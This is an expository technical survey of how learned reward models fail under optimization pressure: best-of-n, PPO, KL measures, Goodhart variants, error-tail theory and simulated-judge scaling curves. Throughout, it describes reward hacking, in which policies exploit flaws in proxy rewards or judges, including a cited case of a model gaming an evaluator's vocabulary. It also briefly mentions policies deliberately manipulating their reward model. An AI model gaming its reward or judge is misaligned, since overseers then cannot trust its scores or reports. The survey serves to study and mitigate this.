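# How learned reward signals hold up under increasing optimization pressure

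## Learned rewards and how optimization pressure is measured

A learned reward is a score that one trained model assigns to another's output as a stand-in for human judgement. Developers of language models use these scores during training to make high-scoring responses more likely. Once the model is in use, they may also have it write several responses to a question and show only the one that scores best. In both cases, the score is an imperfect estimate of what people want, and its errors matter more the harder a developer optimizes against it.

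Developers use a learned reward to estimate human judgement because the judgement itself is expensive. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* points out that a person has to check a response carefully to say how helpful it is, or a claim to say how accurate it is, and training requires a score for every response the model produces. One alternative is supervised fine-tuning, in which people write good answers and the model learns to imitate them. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, that this falls short because good written answers are expensive and qualities such as tone or harmlessness rarely come down to one correct response. People find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one.

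### Fitting a reward model to comparisons

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues trained a reward model, a network that predicts which outputs people will prefer, on summaries of Reddit posts. Paid labelers read a post and two candidate summaries and picked the better one. The researchers then took a language model that could already summarize, added a layer that outputs a single number, and trained it on tens of thousands of these choices to predict which summary a person would prefer. OpenAI later used the same steps for a general assistant, InstructGPT, in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022).

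The link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two responses to the same prompt, then

P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If two responses have equal scores, the formula gives each a 50% chance of being preferred. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring response's chance to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. Training adjusts the network to maximize the average log probability that the formula assigns to the choices people made. The formula uses only the difference between scores, so adding five points to every response doesn't change the probabilities. The zero point is therefore a convention, and Stiennon and colleagues set it at the average score of the human-written summaries.

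A learned reward model inherits the noise in its labels and adds errors of its own. In the summarization project by Stiennon and colleagues, labelers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. The researchers also added "What should I do?" to the end of good summaries of posts from a forum for embarrassing stories, where nobody was asking for advice. The smaller of two reward models scored the altered summary higher about two times in three, and the larger model did so about one time in four. In *Lecture 9* of a course on training from human feedback, Lambert calls a reward model's accuracy a proxy for a proxy, because the model approximates a set of comparisons that captures human preferences incompletely.

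### Classifiers, rubrics and constitutions

Comparisons are one of several sources of reward scores. Another is a classifier, which learns from labelled examples to estimate the probability that a response belongs to some category, such as "harmful". A developer can use that probability as a reward or penalty in training, or discard every response whose probability is above a threshold.

A rubric is a list of weighted criteria for one prompt, and a language model judges whether a response meets each criterion. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calculates the reward by adding the positive weights of desirable properties the response has to the absolute values of the negative weights of undesirable properties it avoids. It then divides the sum by the total of all the absolute weights, which puts the reward between 0 and 1. Suppose a medical rubric assigns weights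 of 5 to naming the right drug, 3 to stating the dose and −2 to recommending an unsafe combination. A response that names the drug, omits the dose and avoids the unsafe combination earns (5 + 0 + 2)/10, or 0.7. Language models can also write the criteria. For *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), OpenAI's o3-mini and GPT-4o generated between 7 and 20 criteria per prompt from reference answers in medicine and science, and labelled each as essential, important, optional or a pitfall.

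A constitution is a set of written principles that a model applies when it judges responses to any prompt, so it is more general than a rubric. As with a rubric, people can inspect the text, but the reward still depends on how the judging model interprets it.

All these scores compress something rich into something simpler, a point that *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) takes from earlier work. A single number can still rank responses well for a particular task, so compression alone does no harm. Problems arise only when the score omits or misvalues something and an optimizer can exploit that flaw.

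### Best-of-n and reinforcement learning

Researchers call the model being optimized the policy and treat it as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. The reference policy is the same model before optimization. Two procedures for turning the reference policy into the optimized one dominate the literature.

In best-of-n sampling, the reference policy writes n responses to the same prompt, the reward model scores them, and the system returns the highest-scoring one. The model's parameters don't change. A larger n applies more optimization pressure. The method is crude but can compete with training. With WebGPT, a web-browsing question-answerer, OpenAI found that the best of 64 responses beat its reinforcement learning model, perhaps partly because 64 attempts could visit many more websites.

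Reinforcement learning changes the policy's parameters. In each step, the policy writes responses to a batch of prompts and the reward model scores them. An algorithm then adjusts the parameters to make responses that scored better than expected more likely and the rest less likely. The next step starts from the updated policy. Stiennon and colleagues used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which limits how much the policy can change in a single update. The two rubric papers used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which compares several responses to the same prompt. Developers usually add a KL penalty, which penalizes the policy for moving away from the reference policy.

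### Goodhart's law and overoptimization

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart wrote that a statistical regularity in monetary policy tends to collapse once someone uses it for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later popularized a shorter and more general wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measures overoptimization by comparing two rewards. The proxy reward is the learned score being optimized, and the gold reward is whatever a study treats as the truth. In this paper, the gold reward came from a larger reward model that stood in for the human; other studies use human raters or questions with checkable answers. Overoptimization is the range in which proxy reward keeps rising while gold reward falls.

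One of Gao and colleagues' prompts was a riddle asking what is full of holes but still holds water. With ten draws, the winning answer was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. With a hundred draws, the winner was a sentence about a tornado full of sharp debris, which had a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. With 30,000 draws, the winner was a pothole, with a proxy score of 0.95 and a gold score of 0.55. Because the gold score can vary this much on a single prompt, they had to average over many prompts to see a trend.

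Reward hacking is a wider term that covers any behaviour that raises the proxy reward without serving the goal behind it, whether or not the gold reward falls. Wahi reports a case of hacking without a measured decline, in which a revised prompt in a production system led a model to use vocabulary that a judge rewarded. The share of the model's explanations that the judge passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, while its precision at finding defects did not change. A proxy can also be wrong without causing harm. If a reward model overrates every response by the same amount, it still ranks them correctly, so harder selection does not make the results worse.

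Overoptimization also differs from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples but badly on new ones from the same task. Lambert notes that an overoptimized policy's proxy reward improves even on new prompts. Because the flaw is in the reward model, testing on held-out prompts with the same reward model will not reveal overoptimization.

### Harder optimization and more capable models

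Optimizing a given model harder, with more samples or more training steps, is different from making the model itself more capable, though discussions of Goodhart's law tend to conflate the two. Evidence about the effects of the first does not establish the effects of the second. A more capable model starts with better responses and so has less to gain, but it can also produce high-scoring tricks that a weaker one would never write.

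Experiments can isolate the effect of optimization strength because researchers can vary it directly. With best-of-n, a researcher can draw one large pool of responses and use it to compute the expected result for every smaller n, so the policy, prompts and reward model are identical at every point on the curve. Reinforcement learning isolates the effect slightly less well. Checkpoints from one run share a starting model and a reward model, but the policy changes as it trains and may gain real skill along with undesirable behaviors. Capability is harder to vary alone, since a larger model also starts from a different distribution of responses.

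Gao and colleagues briefly tested the effect of policy size by holding the reward model fixed and comparing policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger policy gained less from optimization, as expected, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same distance from the reference policy, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was almost the same. Two sizes of a 2020-era model are limited evidence. The researchers also warned that their trends might not hold for systems that can deliberately manipulate the proxy, which theirs could not.

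Measuring optimization pressure also requires holding the scorer fixed. Wahi distinguishes adaptation to a fixed evaluator from the cycle in which developers repair the evaluator and the policy then adapts to the repair. A curve for a fixed reward model describes one round of that cycle.

### KL divergence and the best-of-n formula

To compare a little optimization with a lot, researchers need a unit. Most use the KL divergence between the optimized policy π and the reference policy π_ref:

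KL(π ‖ π_ref) = the average, over responses y drawn from π, of log [π(y) / π_ref(y)]

The KL divergence is in nats when computed with natural logarithms. It is zero when π and π_ref are identical, and it grows as π favours responses that π_ref would rarely give. For example, if a system samples from π_ref until a response falls in some accepted set, the KL divergence is the negative log of the probability that a single sample falls in that set. This is about 0.7 nats when half of all responses are accepted and about 4.6 nats when one in a hundred is.

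For best-of-n, the KL divergence from the reference policy is log n − (n−1)/n. We can derive this by ranking every response the reference policy could give from 0 (worst) to 1 (best) by proxy reward, so that a single draw is equally likely to land anywhere on the scale. The best of n draws lands below rank u only if all n of them do, which has probability uⁿ. Best-of-n therefore multiplies the probability density at rank u by the derivative of uⁿ, which is n·uⁿ⁻¹. The KL divergence is the average log of that factor over the responses best-of-n selects, or log n plus (n−1) times the average of log u, which is −1/n.

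| n | log n | (n−1)/n | KL in nats | Equivalent filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 4.16 | 0.98 | 3.2 | keep 1 in 24 |
| 1,000 | 6.91 | 1.00 | 5.9 | keep 1 in 368 |
| 60,000 | 11.00 | 1.00 | 10.0 | keep 1 in 22,000 |

Papers routinely treated the formula as an equality until *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that in general it is only an upper bound. The derivation above assumes a continuous scale, on which no single response has a noticeable probability, but language models choose from a finite set of responses and can give the same one more than once. In the simplest counterexample, a model gives a good or a bad answer with equal probability. Selection can at most make the good answer certain, so the true divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.7 nats, however large n becomes, while the formula gives 3.2 nats at n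 = 64.

Beirami and colleagues also showed that if no response has a probability above δ, the formula overshoots by at most 2n(n−1)δ, so it is nearly exact when n²δ is much smaller than 1. For n = 1,000, this condition requires every response to have a probability far below one in a million. Long answers usually meet it easily. A response of fifty tokens (the word fragments a model writes), each with a probability of one half, has a probability of about 10⁻¹⁵. One-word answers do not meet the condition, and neither does a model that gives nearly the same answer every time.

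### Why equal KL is not equal pressure

The formula for the KL divergence of best-of-n grows with log n, so doubling the number of samples adds at most 0.7 nats. The divergence grows much faster in reinforcement learning, where each step starts from the policy produced by the previous step. In the experiments of Gao and colleagues, without a KL penalty, it grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. OpenAI reported that in tasks such as summarization, reinforcement learning could typically reach about 10 nats before the true objective began to fall. Best-of-n would need about 60,000 samples per prompt to reach the same divergence.

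At the same KL, best-of-n and PPO do not optimize equally hard against the reward model. Stiennon and colleagues noticed that when the two methods reached the same average proxy reward, human labelers rated their summaries about equally, although PPO had moved further from the reference policy. Gao and colleagues found the same pattern on a larger scale, with reinforcement learning needing far more KL than best-of-n both to raise the gold reward and to lower it. Some of that KL comes from changes that don't improve the reward. For example, if a policy learns to open every response with a phrase the reference policy used one time in a hundred, and changes nothing else, its KL is 4.6 nats. That is more than the KL of best-of-64, yet the phrase may have no effect on the reward model's score.

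The wasted KL divergence in reinforcement learning seems to come more from the training procedure than from the objective. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) compares best-of-n with the ideal solution to reinforcement learning under a KL budget, a cap on how far the policy may move. With randomly generated distributions over more than 1,000 possible outputs, the two policies were almost indistinguishable at equal KL for every n up to 1,000. The supporting proofs rely on strong assumptions about how text is generated, and PPO only approximates the ideal solution.

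Distance also doesn't account for where the reward model's errors lie. A policy can move far from the reference policy while producing responses that the reward model scores correctly, or it can begin exploiting a flaw after moving only a little. If one in 10,000 of the reference policy's responses exploits a flaw, and the reward model scores those responses above all others, best-of-64 returns one for fewer than 1% of prompts, best-of-1,000 for about 10%, and best-of-60,000 for nearly all of them. A training run that sampled such a response early could make them common after a modest number of steps.

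For these reasons, Gao and colleagues advise against using KL to compare how much different methods optimize, though it gave clean trends within a single method. When they plotted gold reward against proxy reward instead, best-of-n and reinforcement learning looked much more alike. Reinforcement learning started with a larger gap between the two rewards but reached a higher peak gold reward.

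## Theory: when harder selection stops helping

The simplest mathematical account of an imperfect reward treats its error as random noise. Let G be a response's true value, which a gold reward tries to capture, and let the proxy reward be M = G + ε, where ε is the reward model's error. Suppose that G and ε follow normal (Gaussian) distributions with mean zero and variances a and b. Suppose also that they are independent, so the quality of a response carries no information about how badly the reward model misjudges it. The expected true value of a response with proxy score m is then

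E[G | M = m] = a / (a + b) · m

The fraction a/(a + b) is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences in value. When the true value and the error have equal variances, the fraction is one half. A response that scores 4 points above average is then expected to be 2 points better than average, with the other 2 points due to lucky error. If the error has three times the variance of the true value, the expected true gain for the same score is 1 point.

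The formula applies directly to best-of-n because the winner is a response with a high score. With both variances equal to 1, about 260 draws per prompt bring the average winning score to 4 and the average true value to 2. A thousand draws bring them to only 4.6 and 2.3. Returns diminish, and half of every apparent gain is spurious, but the true value never falls. Larger errors flatten the slope but never make it negative. The declines that Gao and colleagues measured must therefore come from something this model leaves out.

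*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) proves that in the Gaussian model, the average true value of top-scoring responses keeps growing as the threshold rises, even though the correlation between proxy and true value among them shrinks towards zero. In the equal-variance example, the correlation is 0.71 across all responses but below 0.3 among those that score above 4. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this case benign, and it shows that a weakening correlation isn't evidence that true value is falling. The supply of training data separately limits the gain. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) shows that in a Gaussian model, the gain grows no faster than the square root of the log of the number of comparisons.

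### Four forms of Goodhart's law

In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) call the effect of independent noise regressional Goodhart. They consider it unavoidable, because selecting on any inexact measure also selects for its errors. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players on height alone, and describes this form as the easiest to address, since Bayesian statistics can correct for it. The correction multiplies each score by a/(a + b), which gives an unbiased estimate of the top-scoring response's value. But if all scores are equally noisy, their order doesn't change, so the same response is selected.

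In extremal Goodhart, selection reaches a region where the usual relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant describe two ways this can happen. The proxy may be a simplification that fits well over the observed range, like a straight line fitted to a short stretch of a curve. Or the relationship itself may change, as when a wind gauge under-reads at speeds beyond its design limit. A reward model is open to both problems because it learns from comparisons between fairly ordinary responses, while selection with a large n favours unusual ones. *Embedded Agency* likens regressional Goodhart to interpolation and extremal Goodhart to extrapolation, and warns that the extremal form is harder to anticipate because behaviour can change sharply.

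Causal Goodhart arises when proxy and goal are correlated but raising the proxy doesn't raise the goal. In an example from Gao and colleagues, informative answers tend to be longer, so a reward model may learn to reward length, and optimization then produces longer answers that are no better. Manheim and Garrabrant reserve this category for interventions, where the optimizer changes the process that generates the outcomes. Reinforcement learning can do this by training the policy to write longer answers, whereas best-of-n can only pick the longer answers from its pool.

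Adversarial Goodhart requires a second agent with its own goals. The standard example is a possibly apocryphal story from colonial India, where British officials paid a bounty for dead cobras and some people began breeding cobras for the money. A policy that deliberately manipulated its reward model would be another example.

These categories describe mechanisms and often overlap in practice. They don't predict the point at which more selection starts to do harm, but for best-of-n that point can be determined exactly.

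### The best-of-n identity

As in the derivation of the KL formula, let u be a response's rank by proxy reward, from 0 to 1, so that the winner of n draws has probability density n·uⁿ⁻¹. Let Q(u) be the mean true value of responses at rank u. Averaging Q over that density gives the expected true value of the winner:

V(n) = ∫₀¹ Q(u) · n·uⁿ⁻¹ du

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, build their analysis on this identity, which they credit to earlier work by Khalaf and colleagues. The identity depends on the reward model only through how it ranks responses, so stretching or squashing the scores makes no difference as long as their order stays the same.

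As n grows, the density concentrates near u = 1. The chance that the winner comes from the top fraction δ of responses is 1 − (1 − δ)ⁿ. For δ = 1/n this is about 63%, and for δ = 5/n it is above 99%. V(n) is therefore roughly the average of Q over the top 1/n of scores, and Q at lower scores has little effect on it.

Suppose a reward model ranks responses well except at the very top. Let Q(u) = u for the lowest 99% of scores, so that true value rises steadily from 0 to 0.99, and let the top 1% be high-scoring junk with a true value of 0.2. The identity then gives these results:

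| n | Winners from the top 1% | Expected true value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.49 |
| 11 | 10% | 0.83 |
| 64 | 47% | 0.61 |
| 100 | 63% | 0.49 |
| 1,000 | nearly 100% | 0.20 |

Selection helps up to 11 draws, but by 100 draws the whole gain is gone. An accuracy test that averaged over all responses would barely detect the flaw.

The effect of one additional draw shows why a downturn requires Q to bend down. The new draw changes the outcome only if it beats the current winner, and the result then changes by the difference in Q between their two ranks. For any rank u, the probability that the current winner lies below u is uⁿ, and the probability that the new draw lies above it is 1 − u. Adding up the changes in Q, weighted by the probability of jumping across each one, gives

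V(n+1) − V(n) = ∫₀¹ uⁿ(1 − u) dQ(u)

The weight uⁿ(1 − u) is never negative, so if Q never falls, another draw cannot lower the expected value. The weight peaks at u = n/(n+1), so a fall in Q has most of its harmful effect when n is close to the number of draws needed to reach it. Gui and colleagues also prove that V(n) has no more turning points than Q. If Q rises to a single peak and then falls, V(n) either does the same or moves in only one direction, so the best stopping point is just before the first draw that fails to help. A brief dip in Q may not cause a dip in V(n), because averaging can smooth it out.

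The identity also limits what a best-of-n test can establish. A flaw confined to the top fraction δ of responses changes V(n) by at most nδ times the range of true values, so a test at small n won't detect a rare enough flaw. Gui and colleagues prove that a rising curve measured up to any finite n cannot rule out a later fall.

These results assume only that the draws are independent, ties are negligible, and the policy stays fixed. Reinforcement learning breaks the last assumption because each update changes the distribution of responses that defines the ranks. The curves for easy and hard prompts may also peak at different values of n, so their average may have several turning points.

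### Three kinds of error tail

The identity does not show what would make Q bend. Gui and colleagues answer this for the case where true values are bounded above and below and errors are independent of them. The result depends on the tail of the error distribution, meaning how quickly very large errors become rare.

In the simplest case, half of all responses are good (value 1) and half are bad (value 0). A score of 4 can come from a good response with an error of 3 or a bad response with an error of 4. How much more likely the good response is depends on how much rarer the larger error is. With Gaussian errors of standard deviation 1, an error of 4 is 33 times rarer than an error of 3, and this ratio grows with the score. The Laplace distribution falls off exponentially on both sides of its centre, so with a scale of 1, each additional point makes an error 2.7 times rarer, however large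 the error is. Student's t distribution is a common heavy-tailed model, and its tails fall off as a power of the error's size. With three degrees of freedom, an error of 4 is 2.5 times rarer than an error of 3, but an error of 100 is only 4% rarer than an error of 99.

| Proxy score | Chance the response is good, Gaussian error | Laplace error | Student's t error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 82% | 73% | 75% |
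| 4 | 97% | 73% | 71% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 73% | 60% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 73% | 51% |

The same pattern holds for any bounded true value. With Gaussian errors, harder selection keeps raising the winner's expected value towards the maximum. With Laplace errors, the expected value levels off between the starting mean and the maximum. With heavy-tailed errors, extreme scores eventually carry almost no information about quality, so the expected value returns to the starting mean, the same as picking a response at random. In that case, if any n beats random choice, some finite n must work best.

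When the reward signal's error is Gaussian, improvement is slow even in cases where it never stops. If true values are spread evenly up to a maximum, the gap between the selected value and that maximum shrinks in proportion to 1/√(log n), where n is the number of draws. Increasing n from 100 to 10,000 closes only about 30% of the gap.

For heavy-tailed errors, the peak can come early. Gui and colleagues calculated the best n when good and bad responses are equally common. It was 5 for Student's t errors with one degree of freedom, 11 with three, and between 22 and 24 with five. The shape of the tail sets where the peak lies. Tripling the size of the errors left these optima nearly unchanged, because the amount of noise mainly affects the peak's height.

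Errors with only slightly heavy tails can look harmless in experiments. In simulated pools of up to 512 responses, Gui and colleagues found that the true value of the selected response clearly turned down for Student's t errors with 2.5 to 6 degrees of freedom, at every correlation between proxy and true value that they tried. With 30 degrees of freedom, it kept rising up to the full pool of 512, although the theory implies that it eventually falls. Mixing even a tiny share of heavy-tailed errors into Gaussian ones eventually returns the true value to its starting mean, and a smaller share only delays this. Overall accuracy doesn't identify the tail, so Gui and colleagues recommend plotting how quickly known bad responses become rarer as scores rise, though this plot covers only the responses someone has collected.

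Whether harder selection helps also depends on how large true value can get. If it can be extreme, a very high score may reflect an extraordinary response, and the outcome depends on whether true value or error has the heavier tail. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds that, for power-law tails, the score and true value become negatively correlated among the top scores when the error has the heavier tail. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso prove a related result for heavy tails in training with a KL penalty. For answer quality, however, it seems more natural to assume an upper limit, since a correct and clear answer leaves little room for one a thousand times better.

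### When error depends on quality

Independence is the assumption most likely to fail in practice. A reward model is usually trained on many competent responses and few bizarre ones, so it is likely to make larger errors on the bizarre ones. Gui and colleagues show that this difference in error size alone can reverse the Gaussian result.

Suppose again that half of all responses are good. Good responses have an average score of 1 with a standard deviation of 1, and bad responses have an average score of 0 with a standard deviation of 2. The reward model is right on average and its errors are Gaussian. A response that scores 1 has a 69% chance of being good. At a score of 3 the chance is 45%, at 4 it is 14%, and at 5 it is under 2%. The chance falls because a score of 5 is four standard deviations above the average for good responses but only two and a half above the average for bad ones.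 As n grows, best-of-n comes to select a bad response almost every time, whereas choosing at random would select one half the time.

In general, if Gaussian errors are largest at one level of true value, selection converges to that level. In the log of the Gaussian density at a score s, the term that depends on the spread of the errors grows with s², while the term that depends on the true value grows only with s. Differences in spread therefore outweigh differences in quality at extreme scores. For the same reason, selection works very well when errors are largest for the best responses. In simulations with errors largest for bad responses, Gui and colleagues found downturns in four of six settings. In the largest downturn, best-of-n did worse than random choice. One of the four settings had a downturn despite an overall ranking accuracy of 0.83. Downturns were rare in their tests on real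 reward models.

Dependence can also take the form of a correlation between true value and error. Majka and El-Mhamdi extend the regressional formula to this case. If c is the covariance between the two, the slope a/(a + b) becomes

(a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

With a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, the slope is −0.25, so a gain of 4 in the proxy score goes with a loss of 1 in true value. Majka and El-Mhamdi rule this out by assuming that true value varies more than error does, which keeps the slope positive. Without that assumption, selection can be harmful even in a purely Gaussian model. But the slope is the same at every score, so the harm begins with the second draw, and true value cannot rise first and then fall.

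In their second example, true value follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 1 and a minimum of 0, and the errors are heavy-tailed, with large errors concentrated on responses with low true value. In one version, the chance of an error above x is 1/x², and the average true value among responses with a proxy score above 20 is about 0.0025. If the heavy-tailed errors were independent of true value, the average true value would fall back to the mean of 1 under harder selection, but here it approaches the minimum of 0. Within this family, a lighter error tail makes the average fall faster, the opposite of what the independent case would suggest. Predicting the outcome therefore requires knowing which responses the errors fall on, as well as how heavy their tail is.

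### Hackable and unhackable rewards

The results so far concern choosing one response from a fixed pool. Reinforcement learning theory usually studies a Markov decision process, in which an agent takes actions over many steps and collects a reward for each. For this setting, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a pair of reward functions hackable if switching from some policy π to another policy π′ would raise the proxy reward but lower the true reward. Otherwise the pair is unhackable, and a policy change that raises the proxy reward never lowers the true reward.

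Almost no useful proxy is unhackable. Skalse and colleagues prove that when policies can choose actions with any probabilities, a pair of rewards is unhackable only if both rank all policies identically or one ranks all policies as equal. The proof depends on linearity, meaning that a policy's expected reward is the average reward of its actions, weighted by how often it takes them.

A one-step example shows how strict this is. Suppose three responses A, B and C have true values of 0, 1 and 3 and proxy rewards of 0, 2 and 3, so the proxy ranks them correctly. A policy that always gives B earns a proxy reward of 2 and a true reward of 1. A policy that gives A or C with equal probability earns 1.5 on both. Switching from the mixed policy to always giving B raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward, so the pair of rewards is hackable. Yet best-of-n with this proxy could never do harm,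 because Q never falls when the proxy ranks responses correctly.

Restricting the available policies can make useful, unhackable proxies possible. Skalse and colleagues describe a robot that may clean any combination of three rooms, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic and bedroom is unhackable. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner would prefer. When the rooms differ in value, whether a proxy can ignore the differences depends on their size. A proxy that values all rooms equally is unhackable if their true values are 1, 1.5 and 2. If the last value is 3 instead, the proxy ranks cleaning the first two rooms above cleaning the third alone, although the first two are worth only 2.5 together.

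The definition depends only on whether a harmful change exists, not on how likely an optimizer is to make it or how much damage it would do. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that this is conservative and suggest studying proxies that are safe under limited optimization. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) applies the definition to just two policies, the reference policy and the one optimized for the current learned reward. This makes the requirement much easier to meet, since it is violated only if the optimized policy earns more proxy reward than the reference policy but less true reward.

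### The geometry of divergence

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, study the path a policy takes during optimization. They represent each policy as a point whose coordinates record how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. The possible policies form a polytope, a solid with flat faces. Each reward function corresponds to a direction in this space, and the angle between the proxy and true rewards measures how much they disagree.

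Inside the polytope, a step in the proxy's direction also raises the true reward as long as the angle between the two rewards is less than 90 degrees. Eventually the path reaches a face and can't continue straight. The optimizer then moves along the face in whatever direction still raises the proxy, which may lower the true reward.

Suppose a policy divides 6 units of effort between accuracy, which takes 2 units per point, and polish, which takes 1. The true reward counts only accuracy, while the proxy adds accuracy and polish. Starting from zero, steepest ascent on the proxy raises both equally until the effort runs out at 2 points each, where the true reward is 2 and the proxy is 4. The policy can then raise the proxy further by trading accuracy for polish, until it has 6 points of polish and no accuracy. The proxy is now 6 and the true reward is back to 0. Neither reward contains any noise,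 and the true reward falls entirely because the policy's effort is limited.

Karwowski and colleagues tested how often such falls occur in small simulated environments, including grids, random networks of states and branching trees. They mixed each true reward with a second random reward to create proxies at various angles to it. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of experiments. This frequency depends on how they generated the environments and proxies, so it is not an estimate for language models. The geometric argument is more general and explains why falls become more likely with larger angles and later in optimization, when the path has turned at more faces.

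They also derive a stopping rule that requires an upper bound θ on the angle. The optimizer should stop when the proxy gain per unit of distance falls below sin θ times the length of the proxy's reward vector. In the example above, the angle is 45 degrees and the threshold is 1. The proxy gains 1.41 per unit of distance on the first stretch and 0.45 on the second, so the optimizer stops at 2 points each, where true reward peaks.

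In the simulations, the rule prevented every fall but gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. It loses reward because it stops early enough to be safe for every possible true reward within the angle. If the true reward in the example had counted only polish, which is also 45 degrees from the proxy, stopping early would have lost 4 of the 6 available points. The guarantee also fails if θ is too small, and the result can then be as bad as with no stopping rule. For a language model, the number of possible states is too large to compute the polytope, and estimating the angle would require some access to the true reward.

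### Omitted features

*Consequences of misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) considers a proxy that omits some of the features people value. According to Skalse and colleagues' summary, optimizing such a proxy can drive the true reward arbitrarily low under two assumptions. The first is decreasing marginal utility, meaning that each extra unit of a feature is worth less than the one before, so the last remaining units of a neglected feature are the most valuable. The second is increasing opportunity cost, meaning that each extra unit of a rewarded feature requires a larger sacrifice elsewhere.

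Suppose the amounts of two features, x and y, must satisfy x² + y² = 100, and true value is log x + log y. An even split gives about 7.1 of each and a true value of 3.9. Optimizing a proxy that counts only x keeps increasing x at the expense of y. Raising x from 8 to 9 lowers y by 1.6, and raising it from 9 to 10 lowers y by the remaining 4.4. Most of the loss in true value comes in the last tenth of a point of proxy reward, as x rises from 9.9 to 10. True value is still 3.7 at x = 9, but it falls to 1.5 at x = 9.99 and has no lower limit as x approaches 10.

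The result depends on the two features competing, and the loss is unlimited only if the true value has no floor. If a reward counts facts and ignores caveats, a length limit on answers makes the two compete, because every added fact leaves less space for caveats. Omitting correct spelling from the reward would matter much less, since a policy can usually spell correctly without giving up anything the reward counts.

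## Curves measured against a simulated human judge

The theory gives conditions under which gold reward rises and then falls, but the shape of the curve for an actual language model has to be measured. Measuring it with people is expensive because neighbouring points differ only slightly, so each point needs many labels. In 2022, Gao and colleagues avoided this cost by using a large reward model in place of the human judge. Several later studies use the same design with larger models.

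### A reward model in place of the labelers

All the models in the 2022 experiments belonged to the GPT-3 family. The gold model was the 6-billion-parameter reward model that OpenAI had built for InstructGPT. The policy had 1.2 billion parameters and had already learned from human demonstrations to follow instructions. In each pair of responses to the same prompt, the researchers marked the one with the higher gold score as preferred. They used 90,000 of the resulting 100,000 comparisons to train proxy reward models and kept the rest for testing. The proxies ranged from 3 million to 3 billion parameters. The researchers left out two smaller ones that performed close to chance.

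The researchers then optimized the policy against each proxy, using either best-of-n or PPO, and scored the responses with the gold model. They shifted the scores so that the starting policy averaged zero and scaled the gold scores to a variance of one. A gold reward of 1 is therefore one standard deviation above the starting average. The main PPO runs had no KL penalty, because a penalty widened the gap between proxy and gold reward in this setup.

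The proxies learned only from the gold model's choices, so the gold model's reward is the true reward by construction. Any gap between proxy and gold reward arises because the proxy failed to reproduce the gold model from a limited number of comparisons.

### Two formulas and their peaks

Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against the square root of the KL divergence, d = √KL. The square root is a natural unit of distance. Shifting a normal distribution by δ standard deviations, for example, produces a KL divergence of δ²/2, so d grows in proportion to the shift. Two formulas fitted the curves:

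Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

R is the gold reward, and α and β are constants fitted separately for each method. Roughly, α determines how quickly gold reward rises, and β determines how quickly the gains shrink. Only the reinforcement learning formula has a logarithm, and it applies to d, not to the KL divergence.

The αd term matches the Gaussian model of independent errors, where true value is a fixed fraction of the winning score. That score grows roughly as √(2 log n), which is proportional to d for large n. With only Gaussian noise, β would be zero. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the β term to extremal Goodhart, but this is an interpretation of the fit that they did not test separately.

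The peak of each curve is the point where its slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, which gives

d = α/(2β), with a peak gold reward of α²/(4β)

For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β log d − β, which gives

d = exp(α/β − 1), with a peak gold reward of β · exp(α/β − 1)

One caption in the paper calls α/(2β) the maximum gold score for best-of-n, but by the formula it is the distance at which the score peaks.

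Suppose, for example, that best-of-n has the made-up values α = 1 and β = 0.25, chosen for easy arithmetic. The peak is then at d = 2, or 4 nats, which corresponds to about 147 samples per prompt.

| n | KL in nats | d | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 4.0 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 16.0 | 4.00 | 0 |

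The curve is flat near its peak. Drawing ten samples gives 83% of the maximum gain, and drawing 1,000 instead of the optimal 147 loses 5% of it. A developer who misjudges the best n by a factor of five or so loses little. In this formula, gold reward always returns to its starting level at four times the KL divergence of the peak.

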